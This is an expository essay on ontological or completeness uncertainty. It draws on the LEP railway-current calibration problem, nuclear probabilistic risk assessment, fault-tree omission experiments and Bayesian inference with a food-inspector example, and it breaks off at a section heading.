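# Ontological uncertainty: what a model leaves out, and why statistics gives it too little weight

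## What ontological uncertainty is

Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a model includes everything that matters to the question it is meant to answer. Every model fixes in advance which things, causes and outcomes are possible, whether it describes a physical system with equations, lists the ways a reactor can fail or forecasts an economy. Its probabilities cover only those possibilities, so someone can accept every number in the model and still doubt that it includes everything relevant. The adjective comes from ontology, the branch of philosophy concerned with what exists.

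Several fields have their own names for this problem. Some economists call it fundamental or radical uncertainty, analysts of industrial accidents call it completeness uncertainty, and Brian Wynne and Andy Stirling, who study science and policy, call it ignorance. It is also one part of deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, probabilities or values. The usual examples are wars and financial crashes, but people argue afterwards about who foresaw what. A measurement in particle physics is a clearer example, because the physicists wrote down what their model contained and later found what was missing.

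### The trains at LEP

The Z boson is one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. From 1989 to 2000 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produced Z bosons in the Large Electron Positron collider (LEP), a ring about 27 kilometres round in which beams of electrons and positrons collided head on. To find the Z boson's mass, physicists varied the beam energy and recorded how the rate of Z production rose and fell, so any error in the beam energy caused an error in the measured mass. Bravin, Brun and colleagues (1997), in *The Influence of Train Leakage Currents on the LEP Dipole Field*, estimated that the four LEP experiments together could reach a statistical accuracy of about 1 MeV (a million electronvolts, a unit used for both energy and mass). To match this, the beam energy had to be known to roughly 20 parts in a million. Because all four experiments used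 the same beams, they shared any error in the beam energy, and comparing their results could not reveal it.

CERN could measure the beam energy to better than 1 MeV. The spins of the circulating particles gradually line up, and they precess, like tilted tops, at a rate proportional to the energy. A pulsed magnet destroys the alignment when its frequency matches that rate, so the matching frequency gives the energy. The method did not work while the beams were colliding, so physicists used it a few times a week, usually at the end of a fill, the roughly twelve hours that one load of particles circulated. For the remaining hours they calculated the energy from a model.

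Wenninger (2017), in *Energy Calibration and Stray Fields at LEP*, lists what the 1993 version of that model included: tides, which stretch the ring by about a millimetre; seasonal changes in the ring's circumference; the temperature of the tunnel; stray fields from the bars that feed the magnets; the field in a reference magnet; and corrections for the accelerating system. Some of these had been surprises. The first calibrations, in 1991, showed fluctuations that no one could explain until a ground-motion specialist from SLAC, an American accelerator laboratory, suggested tides. In 1993 the physicists traced an unexpected drift over several weeks to underground water.

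By the spring of 1994 the model seemed to account for everything except a rise of 5 MeV in a single experiment. *A Study of the Magnetic Dipole Field of LEP* (Dehning, Drees and Geitz, 1996) describes other unexplained observations from 1993, including sudden jumps equivalent to 5 MeV in the reference magnet's readings in 5 to 10 per cent of fills. The magnetic probes used until then had been in the reference magnet, in a temperature-regulated room on the surface. In 1995 the LEP team put probes into two of the bending magnets in the tunnel. These recorded a field that fluctuated all day, rose slowly over hours, and was quiet between midnight and about half past four in the morning.

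The cause was the French railway line out of Geneva, which ran on direct current. Up to a quarter of the current that should have returned to the power station along the rails leaked into the ground. Some of it entered the LEP tunnel, flowed along the metal pipe that held the beams, and left near the Versoix river. Each surge slightly strengthened the field of the bending magnets, and their iron did not fully relax afterwards. Over a ten-hour fill, the beam energy typically rose by a few MeV. On 13 November 1995 the team recorded the voltages on the rails and the beam pipe together with the magnetic field, and all three changed as the 16:50 express left for Paris. The following July they fed the recorded current through a LEP magnet on a test bench and got the same changes in the field.

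The beam energy rose during a fill and was calibrated at the end, so the calibrated figure was too high for most of the collisions. In *Phenomenology of LEP 2 Physics*, Ellis (1997) judged that this effect could be larger than the quoted error on the Z mass, which was about 2 MeV.

### A wide error bar and a missing cause

A model is a simplified description of part of the world that can be used to calculate what to expect. Its frame is the variables, causes and possible outcomes it allows for. Parameters are quantities inside the frame whose values somebody has to fix or estimate, such as the change in beam energy, in MeV, when the tunnel warms by one degree. The frame of the 1993 energy model included the moon but not the railway. In the calculations, leaving out the railway was equivalent to including it with an effect known to be exactly zero.

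Statisticians distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether the next collision will produce a Z. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the exact effect of a warm tunnel, and more study can reduce it. Both examples concern items already in the frame, as does doubt about which of several listed models is right, so all of this is within-model uncertainty. A missing cause is also a matter of ignorance, and in that sense epistemic, but the usual methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty start from a parameter or a set of rival models, and an unlisted cause has no parameter and isn't in any of the models.

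Suppose each of *n* measurements equals the true mass, plus a shift *b* that is the same every time, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The average of the measurements then scatters around the true mass plus *b*, with a typical error of σ/√*n*. More data shrink σ/√*n* but do not change *b*. If the physicists know about the cause of *b*, they estimate the shift, subtract it, and widen the error bar to cover the remaining uncertainty in the estimate. If they do not know about the cause, they neither correct for it nor widen the error bar. If σ/√*n* is 1 MeV and an unlisted cause shifts every reading by 5 MeV, the true mass is five error bars from the centre of the published interval. With four times as much data, the error bar halves and the true mass is ten error bars away.

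The width of an error bar therefore doesn't show whether the frame is complete. Physicists look for hidden shifts by repeating a measurement at other times, with other instruments and under other assumptions. Bailey (2016), whose example of an "unknown unknown" is the LEP trains, explains in *Not Normal* that such checks can fail because a change of conditions exposes a hidden effect only if it changes the size of that effect. The reference magnet illustrates this. It was in a room on the surface, where no beam pipe ran, so the leakage current never passed through it, and repeating its readings any number of times would not have revealed the trains.

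### Knight's uncertainty

Ontological uncertainty differs in kind from the uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk in 1921. In Knight's sense, people can measure the odds under risk but not under uncertainty.

Ellsaesser and Fioretti (2022), in *Two Measures of Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with two urns that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Urn A holds equal numbers of black and white balls. Urn B also holds black and white balls, but in undisclosed proportions. Ellsaesser and Fioretti read urn B as Knight's case, in which the person drawing knows every possible result but not the probabilities. In the ontological case, the person cannot rule out that the urn holds something other than black and white balls.

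Someone facing urn B can still compare bets by their worst outcomes, or work with a range of probabilities from zero to one, because every ball is either black or white. Both methods require a complete list of possibilities. At LEP, a physicist who considered the extreme effects of temperature, tides and groundwater, without assigning probabilities to any of them, would still not have known about the effect of the railway.

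### Five levels, and an owner

*Don't know, can't know*, by the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the sociologist Hauke Riesch (2011), gives a finer classification. It distinguishes three levels of uncertainty within a model (about events, parameters and the choice of model) and two outside it (about acknowledged and unknown inadequacies in the modelling). LEP provides an example of each.

Event uncertainty remains when the model and its parameters are both settled. Even if the beam energy were known exactly, theory would still give only a probability that a collision produces a Z. There was parameter uncertainty about quantities such as the temperature coefficient. There was model uncertainty about whether to include the reference magnet's drifting readings when extrapolating the beam energy. On 11 October 1993, the extrapolation without them missed the measured energy by 2.5 MeV.

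The unexplained jumps of 1993 were an acknowledged inadequacy. Dehning and colleagues state that the energy model of the time could not account for them, and this admission led to the probes in the tunnel. The railway's effect was an unknown inadequacy, and for most of LEP's first five years no recorded anomaly pointed to it.

A single published figure can carry all five kinds of uncertainty at once, so the "levels" shouldn't be read as steps on a ladder. An item can also move from one level to another. Between 1993 and 1995 the physicists knew that something was wrong but had no idea what, so the effect was an acknowledged inadequacy while its cause was still an unknown one. Once they had traced the current to trains, they added trains to the model as another influence with an estimated size, and the remaining doubt about them became parameter uncertainty. In slides from the year before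 the paper, Spiegelhalter (2010) used "ignorance" for unknown inadequacies and "limited information" for parameters. These terms fit the example well, because the trains' influence moved from the first category to the second.

An item can move like this without any change in the railway because uncertainty, in Spiegelhalter and Riesch's account, is a relation with an object (what someone is uncertain about), a source (why) and an owner (who). At LEP, the object was the beam energy during a fill, the source was a lack of knowledge about currents in the tunnel, and the owner was the group responsible for the energy calibration. A railway engineer at the time had no doubt that direct-current lines leak current, so it makes little sense to ask how uncertain the Z mass was in 1993 without asking for whom. Spiegelhalter and Riesch conclude that every expression of uncertainty rests on somebody's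 judgements and on assumptions that may be inadequate, and that an unconditional statement of uncertainty remains an aspiration.

In the Stats + Stories episode *The Art of Uncertainty*, Spiegelhalter defines uncertainty as "the conscious awareness of ignorance". By that definition, nobody at CERN in 1990 was uncertain about trains, because nobody there was thinking about them. Ellsaesser and Fioretti accept this consequence. They hold that uncertainty begins only when something unimagined enters the set of possibilities and upsets related beliefs.

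Their example is the biotechnology industry. Until 1989 most of its firms expected to grow into drug makers themselves, and regarded their alliances with large pharmaceutical companies as temporary. In 1990 they realised that many of the contracts contained "poison pills", terms designed to extract their knowledge and profit. Maps of the industry's causal beliefs, based on a consultancy's annual reports, show the number of links between concepts dropping sharply that year. The maps stabilised again from 1991.

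The biotechnology case captures the shock well, but it seems too narrow as a general account because it leaves no room for doubt before the surprise. Ontological uncertainty can be about the whole list rather than a particular missing item, since a person can consciously doubt that a list is complete without being able to name anything it lacks. The LEP physicists had good reason for such doubt in 1994, because tides and groundwater had each surprised them within the previous three years.

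### Two meanings of "ontological"

The term owes much to work on innovation by the economist David Lane and his co-author Robert Maxfield. *Ontological uncertainty and innovation* (Lane and Maxfield, 2005) separates three kinds of uncertainty, which an earlier working paper of theirs defines. Truth uncertainty is about whether a proposition is true, semantic uncertainty is about what a proposition means, and ontological uncertainty is about what kinds of entities exist in the agent's world. They hold that most of economics deals only with truth uncertainty.

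At LEP, one question of truth is whether the beam energy in a given fill exceeded 45,590 MeV. A question of meaning is what "the energy" refers to, which matters because the energy of a circulating beam and the energy available in a collision require different corrections. A question of ontology is whether French locomotives are among the things that determine the energy.

The LEP example differs in one respect from the cases that mainly interest Lane and Maxfield. The trains were already running, and the physicists had overlooked them. Lane and Maxfield are mainly interested in people who bring new entities into being, such as the firms whose dealings created a market around a technology for distributed control. In such cases, part of the list is missing because part of the world does not exist yet, so even a thorough inspection of the present would not complete it. A frame can be incomplete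 for either reason, and methods that suit an overlooked railway may be useless for a market that its future participants have yet to invent.

The term has nearly the opposite meaning in some other literature. Many writers on probability use "ontological" or "ontic" for chance in the world itself, in contrast to epistemic uncertainty, which belongs to the observer. Ellsaesser and Fioretti observe that the economist Paul Davidson, for example, uses "ontological uncertainty" for the probabilistic sort, and that what he calls epistemic is close to what Lane and Maxfield call ontological. In Davidson's usage, the ontological uncertainty at LEP would be the randomness of individual collisions, the one component that more data reliably average away. The sense that matters for omissions is uncertainty about what the frame contains, and chance in the world already has its own name, aleatory uncertainty.

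### Four ways of leaving something out

A frame can omit something for different reasons, and the reason affects what can be done about it. The modellers may have left it out on purpose or judged it negligible. They may not know about it, though other people do. Or nobody may have thought of it.

Every model leaves things out on purpose, since a model that contained everything would be useless. Dehning and colleagues sampled the magnetic field every 2 to 30 seconds but used 15-minute averages for most of their analysis. They knew about the faster movements and left them out, keeping an estimate of the scatter. Such an omission can do harm when people who later use the result forget about it, but the modeller can always put the detail back.

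A modeller who leaves out a factor as negligible may be wrong about it. The leakage current ran clockwise through one part of the LEP ring and anticlockwise through the rest, so its rapid fluctuations strengthened the field on one side while weakening it on the other. Dehning and colleagues reasoned that these effects balance over the whole ring and do not change the average beam energy. Their argument is good, and because they wrote it down, others can check it.

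Before 1995, the trains themselves were among the effects that the physicists had missed but others knew about. Bailey writes that no one thought of them. That was true of the physicists, but people outside the laboratory had long known that railways could produce stray currents. Wenninger dates the first discussion of these currents to 1898 and recalls that the explanation came from an electrician at the Swiss electricity company EOS, who knew the effect well as a source of corrosion and electrical noise. Bravin and colleagues credit a Mr Fleury of the Geneva public utility, who won a bottle of champagne offered for a useful hint. The accounts disagree about the employer, but in both the explanation came from someone who worked in electricity supply. Until then, according to Ellis, the search for electrical interference had concentrated on CERN's own site. The physicists could have added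 trains to their list by talking to someone from another profession, without a new experiment or theory.

That remedy fails for what nobody has conceived. In the nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from the rate at which it loses heat. He could not have included the heat from radioactive decay, and no colleague could have told him about it, because radioactivity was not discovered until 1896. Such omissions can be identified only in retrospect, and at the time they are hard to distinguish from things that someone else knows. Even with the trains in the model, Dehning and colleagues could not explain two jumps in the reference magnet that no tunnel probe had registered, or why a tunnel magnet's field kept rising in the hours when no trains ran. They therefore could not tell whether an engineer somewhere already knew the answer or nobody had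 yet thought of it.

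## How risk analysis lists accidents and misses some

The physicists at LEP could compare their energy model with measurements, and they eventually found that it left something out. Engineers who estimate the chance of a meltdown at a particular reactor can rarely make that check, because no meltdown has happened there. Instead, in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they list the ways an accident can happen, estimate how likely each one is, and add up the results.

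Engineers use the method wherever accidents are rare and serious. Ericson's (1999) slides on the subject list applications to accidental weapon launches and industrial robots going astray. The method is most developed in nuclear power, where the landmark is the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

### From one power cut to a total

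This example illustrates the steps with invented numbers and a plant much simpler than any real one. The analyst starts from an initiating event, which disturbs normal operation and makes the safety systems necessary. In this case, the plant loses electricity from the grid, which happens on average 0.05 times a year, or once in twenty years. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the plant now needs emergency electricity and a pump to cool the core.

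Next the analyst draws an event tree, which runs forward in time from the initiating event and splits at each safety system depending on whether it works. If emergency electricity fails, the core overheats. If it is available, the pump either runs and keeps the core cool, or fails and lets it overheat. The tree therefore has three paths, two of which end in a damaged core.

A fault tree supplies the probabilities at the splits. It works backward from a failure to its possible causes and joins them with "and" or "or". Emergency electricity fails if generator A *and* generator B fail, *or* if the fuel supply they share fails. Suppose that each generator fails 2 times in 100, the fuel supply once in 1,000 and the pump 2 times in 1,000, all independently.

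Engineers combine the trees to find the smallest sets of failures that are enough to damage the core, called minimal cut sets. This plant has three.

| Combination of failures | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power lost, both generators fail | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Grid power lost, fuel supply fails | 0.05 × 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Grid power lost, pump fails | 0.05 × 0.002 | 0.00010 |
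| Total | | 0.00017 |

The total is one damaged core in about 5,900 years. Simple addition counts twice any occasion when the pump and the fuel supply both fail, but the probabilities are so small that this overstates the total by only about a tenth of one per cent. A real PRA has many initiating events and a very large number of combinations, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Why the total is a lower bound

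Let *L* be the event that at least one listed combination occurs, and *U* the event that the core is damaged by any route, listed or not. Every listed combination damages the core, so P(*L*) ≤ P(*U*). The difference is the probability of an accident that happens only by unlisted routes. If the probabilities on the list are right, the PRA's total is therefore a lower bound on the true figure, and the two are equal only if that difference is zero.

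Suppose that about once in 2,000 years the nearby river floods the basement where the generators and the pump stand, and no one involved has thought of this. The flood adds 0.0005 a year to the accident frequency. The true frequency is then 0.00067 a year, about four times the total in the table, although every number in the table is correct.

Analysts also leave out things that would prevent accidents. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, mention PRAs that give no credit to a plant's main feedwater system, its normal water supply, in any disturbance. At the NRC's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012), held with the American power industry's research body, participants gave a high significance rating to a similar gap in the analysis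 of fires, the omission of actions by which operators could restore a lost function. If the analyst of the simple plant had ignored the chance that engineers reconnect the grid before the core overheats, the total would be too high. The total is therefore guaranteed to be a lower bound only if everything left out is an accident. Since the two kinds of error can partly cancel, nobody can tell from the total alone whether a given PRA's total is too high or too low.

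### Where the uncertainty band comes from

Nobody knows the input probabilities exactly, so analysts give each one a range, draw a value at random from every range many thousands of times, and report the spread of the resulting totals. In the simple plant, suppose the grid fails 0.03 to 0.08 times a year, each generator 1 to 4 times in 100, the fuel supply 0.5 to 2 times in 1,000, and the pump 1 to 4 times in 1,000. The total is 0.000048 with every input at its best value and 0.00061 with every input at its worst. The true figure, including the flood, is 0.00067, which is above even the worst case because none of the draws include the flood.

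Analysts can be very careful about the uncertainty band and still leave accidents off the list. Drouin and colleagues devote an appendix to cases where two probabilities are estimated from the same data. For example, if two generators are the same make, and that make is equally likely to fail 1 or 3 times in 100, the chance that both fail averages 0.0005, not the 0.0004 given by squaring the average. The correction matters, but it applies only to items already on the list.

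Error bands also tend to be too narrow for the items that a risk analysis does list. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, review experiments in which people set limits that they thought had a 98 per cent chance of containing the true value. Between 20 and 50 per cent of the true values fell outside those limits, instead of the expected 2 per cent. The Reactor Safety Study set its limits by the same procedure. A committee that reviewed the study for the NRC in 1978 was certain that the study's error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much. Its reasons included poor data and faulty statistics, which are flaws in how the study treated what it did include.

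### Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenario

The usual formal definition of risk in this field comes from two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

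R = {⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare catastrophe as equal to a frequent mishap. They preferred to order the scenarios by damage and plot the probability of reaching or exceeding each level. When the probabilities are uncertain, the curve becomes a family of curves. In a 2025 work on quantitative risk analysis, Paté-Cornell still cites the definition for the practice of computing both the probabilities and the consequences of failure scenarios.

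Risk in this sense depends on who is assessing it, as uncertainty does. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a Los Angeles man who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said no, but people who knew about the snake would have said yes. By Kaplan and Garrick's definition, his mistake was in the first term of the triplet, because none of his scenarios included a snake.

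Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had made much the same complaint. They argued that no finite list could cover the infinitely many things that can happen, so they would distrust the result however careful the work. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism of the method but rejected the conclusion that society should not build reactors, because the alternatives also have risks and any analysis of those would be incomplete too. But the omissions need not be equally large, and an analysis of a new technology may well leave out more than an analysis of one with a century of accidents behind it.

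Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding one more scenario, *s* with the index *N* + 1, defined as everything not otherwise on the list, which makes the list logically complete. They thought analysts could use Bayes' theorem to work out the probability of this extra category from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. If unlisted accidents occurred at a rate φ per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years would be e^(−φ*T*), so Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior weight of each possible value of φ by that factor.

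After 1,000 years of reactor operation across all plants without an unlisted accident, a rate of one such accident per 100 years keeps less than a ten-thousandth of its initial weight, while a rate of one per 10,000 years keeps 90 per cent. The record therefore rules out frequent surprises but is only weak evidence about rare ones. Totals like the 0.00017 in the example are in the rare range, where the answer depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

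The evidence for the "other" category is also suspect. Kaplan and Garrick point out that if an unlisted scenario had occurred, analysts would have added it to the list. The count for "other" is therefore always zero, however many unlisted scenarios have occurred. At LEP, the tides and the groundwater were both on the list by 1994, so a count of unlisted influences then would have been zero. A fairer count would include events that were not on the list when they occurred.

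The extra triplet needs a damage as well as a probability. Kaplan and Garrick write this damage as *x*, as they do for the other triplets, but do not explain how to estimate it. Without an estimate, the "other" scenario cannot be placed on their curve. In a later conference talk, Garrick named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all the rest.

### A category of its own

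According to Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, the risk analysts William Vesely and Dale Rasmuson divided uncertainty from lack of knowledge into three types in the 1980s: parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The NRC adopted this division in its guide to the subject, NUREG-1855, which appeared in 2009 and which Drouin and colleagues revised in 2017.

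In the guide, parameter uncertainty concerns input values, such as how often a generator fails. Model uncertainty arises when analysts could represent something in several ways and none is clearly the most correct, for instance how a coolant pump's seals behave once their cooling stops. Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that the PRA does not include. Drouin and colleagues add that incompleteness is strictly a limit on the model's scope rather than an uncertainty, but that it leaves people uncertain about the full range of risks.

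The guide divides the contributors missing from a risk analysis into known and unknown ones. A plant may have no earthquake analysis, or its analysts may lack the resources to work out which fires an earthquake would start. Specialists have not agreed on a method for analysing the effects of ageing or of the way a company is organised. These contributors are all known, and the unknown ones are those that nobody has recognised. Most of what the guide calls completeness uncertainty is therefore deliberate omission, which analysts could correct with more money or a better method.

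Participants in the 2012 workshop raised 133 sources of uncertainty in analyses of fires, earthquakes, shutdown periods and the later stages of accidents. The record describes 78 of them in detail and classifies 54 of those under model uncertainty and six under completeness. These counts include only sources that specialists could name, so they do not show how many contributors remain unknown.

A set of analyses can also leave something out even when each one is sound. Bensi and colleagues observe that analysts usually study earthquakes, high winds and floods separately, and that this may miss the ways in which hazards reinforce one another. Regulators also worry about completeness outside reactor safety. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2017) report that Finland's nuclear regulator, reviewing the planned underground waste repository at Olkiluoto, remarked that current ways of building scenarios may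 partly lack "comprehensiveness".

### What the regulator asks for

The NRC asks the plant's operator either to show that a known omission doesn't matter or to add it to the PRA. Analysts first screen the missing item with a rough argument or a deliberately pessimistic calculation. If someone at the simple plant had thought of the river, they could have assumed that any flood reaching the basement destroys the core, and used the highest flood frequency that the records allow. They could leave the flood out if the result was one in 100 million years, but would have to add it if the result was one in 2,000 years.

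Drouin and colleagues state that analysts cannot bound unknown sources in this way and that decisions must allow for them by other means, such as safety margins. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) includes such means among its five conditions for a change to a plant. The change must meet the regulations or have an explicit exemption, preserve defence in depth, maintain safety margins, come with a monitoring programme, and raise the calculated risk only slightly. The PRA's risk estimate bears directly on the last condition. The NRC calls such decisions "risk-informed", as opposed to "risk-based" decisions, which would follow from the estimate alone.

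A safety margin is the gap between the point at which engineers treat something as failed and the point at which they expect it to fail. In the course's example, a battery counts as empty once it passes a regulatory limit, although it would probably run longer. The spare capacity helps whether the extra demand comes from a listed cause or one that nobody foresaw.

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any single one. A reactor has metal cladding around its fuel, a steel vessel around the core, and a containment building around the vessel. The building can hold back radioactive material whatever damaged the core, so it offers some protection against accidents that no one listed. Layers provide this protection only to the extent that they fail independently. In the simple plant, one flood disabled two generators and a pump that had looked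 like separate protections.

Monitoring is the slowest of these measures. Operators watch how equipment performs after a change and correct what goes wrong. This can uncover a cause the analysis missed if the cause gives warning, as a slow leak does, but not if its first sign is the accident.

None of these measures provides an estimate of how much the PRA omits. They are meant to give protection without one, and how well they work depends on whether the margins and layers happen to be large enough for the unforeseen event that occurs.

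### Is it really a separate kind of uncertainty?

Three risk researchers at the University of Stavanger in Norway think the field should drop the term "completeness uncertainty". Their example is a hamlet of 50 people on a fjord, where a rockslide could set off a great wave. A simple event tree predicts 2 deaths if the warning system works and 40 if it fails, but it leaves out any fishermen who might be on the water. Suppose the wave comes, the warning works, and 2 villagers and 10 fishermen die. The model's error is its prediction minus the true number, 2 − 12 = −10. A bad input, a bad equation and a missing item all produce the same sort of error, so the researchers define model uncertainty as uncertainty about the size of the error, including any error from missing items. An "other" category of the kind Kaplan and Garrick proposed makes the list of possible accidents complete.

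This dispute is partly about words. The NRC uses "model uncertainty" to mean a choice among known approaches, which excludes omissions, while the Norwegian definition automatically includes them. Under the Norwegian definition, the unexplained 5 MeV in a LEP energy reading would count as model error even before anyone knew about the trains.

The more substantial disagreement is about screening. Analysts commonly drop a known item because its probability is low. The Norwegians answer that a probability is a judgement based on some body of knowledge, and that analysts should also consider how strong that knowledge is. They would keep the fishermen in the model even though boats may enter the fjord on only one day a year, because as many as 30 people could be aboard and adding them is easy. They would leave rain in the "other" category, since it is well understood and would change the death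 toll by one at most. To cover underwater landslides, they suggest starting the tree from the wave instead of the rockslide, so that it includes any cause of a wave. The same approach would have helped with the simple plant, where a tree starting from "water in the basement" would have covered the river, a burst pipe and any other source of flooding.

All of these judgements concern items that somebody had already named. The researchers could put limits on the error from the fishermen because they could ask how many boats there are, but nobody can ask such a question about something no one has thought of. Bounding calculations work only for known omissions, so the NRC's distinction between known and unknown omissions seems worth keeping, whatever it is called. The Norwegians themselves see broad agreement on using margins, layers and monitoring to deal with unknown omissions.

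It can be hard to tell whether a real case involves a missing scenario or a wrong parameter. The NRC's course illustrates completeness uncertainty with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where boric acid severely corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. According to the course, analysts who do not identify the full range of conditions around a metal part can miss an important way for it to degrade. But the course also describes cases in which engineers knew of a leak and badly underestimated how fast the acid would corrode the steel, which looks more like a wrong parameter than a missing scenario.

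### The car that would not start

An "other" category helps only if people give it a sensible share of the probability. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on whether they do, using fault trees for a familiar system. *Fault Trees* (reprinted as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) treats such trees as essential tools for judging how complex systems can fail.

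In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, three groups of college students received a fault tree for a car that fails to start and delays a trip by at least a minute. The first group's tree had six named branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. The second group's tree left out starting, ignition and mischief, and the third group's left out the battery, fuel and other engine problems. Every tree ended in a branch for all other problems, and the instructions warned that the named categories were probably incomplete. The students divided 100 such delays among the branches.

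The group that saw the full tree attributed 7.8 of every 100 delays to "all other problems" and 39 to starting, ignition and mischief. The second group's tree left out those three branches, so its members should have attributed 46.8 to "all other problems". They attributed only about 15, and assigned most of the rest to the three branches still shown.

If the second group had forgotten the missing branches altogether and spread the 100 delays over the remaining ones in the same proportions as the first group, "all other problems" would have received 7.8 out of 61, or about 13 in 100. The students' answer was much closer to this than to 46.8, which shows that they neglected the missing branches almost completely.

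When the psychologists repeated the study with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students had been. Another follow-up asked how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason, and people who saw a shortened tree gave lower answers. The missing branches therefore lowered people's estimate of the total probability, as well as changing how they divided it among causes. An incomplete PRA may similarly make a plant look safer the more it leaves out.

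Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers an explanation. In ordinary probability theory an event has the same probability however anyone describes it, but in support theory its judged probability depends on the description. A description's support *s* is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and a person who weighs *A* against *B* judges the probability of *A* to be *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)). The central assumption is that spelling out a description usually increases its support. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, but people tend to judge the longer version more probable.

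In the car experiment, "all other problems" is the short description, and the missing branches are what it does not list. If the first group's shares measure support, the battery, fuel and other engine branches have a combined support of 53.2. For the second group to have given "all other problems" about 15 delays in 100, its support must have been about 9, compared with 46.8 when the first group saw its contents as separate branches. On this reading, packing them into one phrase removed roughly four fifths of their support.

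Later researchers asked whether the students' answers had been reasonable. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may put a cause under a different branch from the one the experimenter intended (ambiguity). A corroded battery cable, for example, could go under the battery or under starting. Or they may trust the diagram, assuming that whoever drew it included the important causes (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied the story that accompanied the tree, and separately recorded which causes people came up with and where they put them. They found that biased availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity sometimes adds to the problem.

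The evidence on expertise is mixed. In *Facts vs. Fears*, mechanics did almost as badly as students. An experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but even they moved too little of the missing share into the last branch.

The figure of 46.8 is an average of other students' guesses, and nobody checked it against a garage's records. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on how much of the tree they can see, but not which answers are right. Under support theory, the full tree may even have inflated the estimates for the branches it named. The inconsistency alone is a problem for risk analysis. An analyst who estimates the "other" line by judgement may well enter a larger number when the list above it is shorter, but the increase is likely to fall far short of what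 the list leaves out.

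## Why statistical inference gives no weight to what the model omits

The students who saw a shortened fault tree assigned too few delays to "all other problems", but their tree did have a branch for them. Most statistical models have no such branch. The analyst lists some hypotheses, divides all of the probability among them, and uses the data to move it from one to another. A hypothesis that is not on the list starts with no probability and can never gain any. This follows from the arithmetic, so it would happen even if the analyst judged every hypothesis on the list perfectly.

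### The food inspector

In Bayesian inference each hypothesis has a prior probability, which it holds before the data arrive, and a posterior probability, which it holds afterwards. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true, connects the two. For hypotheses H₁ to Hₖ and data E, Bayes' theorem gives

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / [P(E | H₁) P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₖ) P(Hₖ)]

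The denominator adds up the same product for every hypothesis on the list, so the posteriors always sum to one.

In an example from the philosophy of science, a food inspector visits a restaurant anonymously, orders five dishes, and tests each with a strip that detects a dangerous strain of salmonella. She considers two hypotheses, that the kitchen is careful and one dish in a hundred carries the strain, or that it is careless and one dish in five does. All five strips turn positive.

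The probability of five positives is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless. With equal priors, the odds are therefore 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless.

But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives out of five only about three times in 10,000. This makes the inspector wonder whether the strips were contaminated, in which case they would turn positive whatever she tested. Suppose she gives contamination a prior of 1 in 1,000, perhaps based on the manufacturer's record of spoiled batches, and divides the remaining probability equally between the two kitchens.

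| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of five positives | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 0.4995 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00000000005 | less than 1 in 20 million |
| Careless kitchen | 0.4995 | 0.00032 | 0.00016 | 14% |
| Contaminated strips | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 86% |

The new hypothesis has a posterior probability of about 86 per cent. A prior of only 1 in 6,000 would have been enough to make it more probable than "careless".

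The odds between the two kitchens are still 3.2 million to one, so the original calculation was right as a comparison. It is wrong only if read as the probability that the kitchen is careless without assuming that one of the two hypotheses is true. Bayes' theorem divides by the total over the listed hypotheses, so the likelihoods affect the posteriors only through their ratios. If both likelihoods had been a thousand times smaller, the posteriors would have been the same. A list on which every hypothesis fits badly can therefore produce posteriors that look as confident as those from a list containing the truth.

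Leaving contaminated strips off the list amounts to giving them a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. Further testing makes the error worse, because each positive strip multiplies the odds for "careless" over "careful" by 20. After ten positive dishes the odds would be about ten trillion to one, even though the strips were the cause.

### Where the posterior settles

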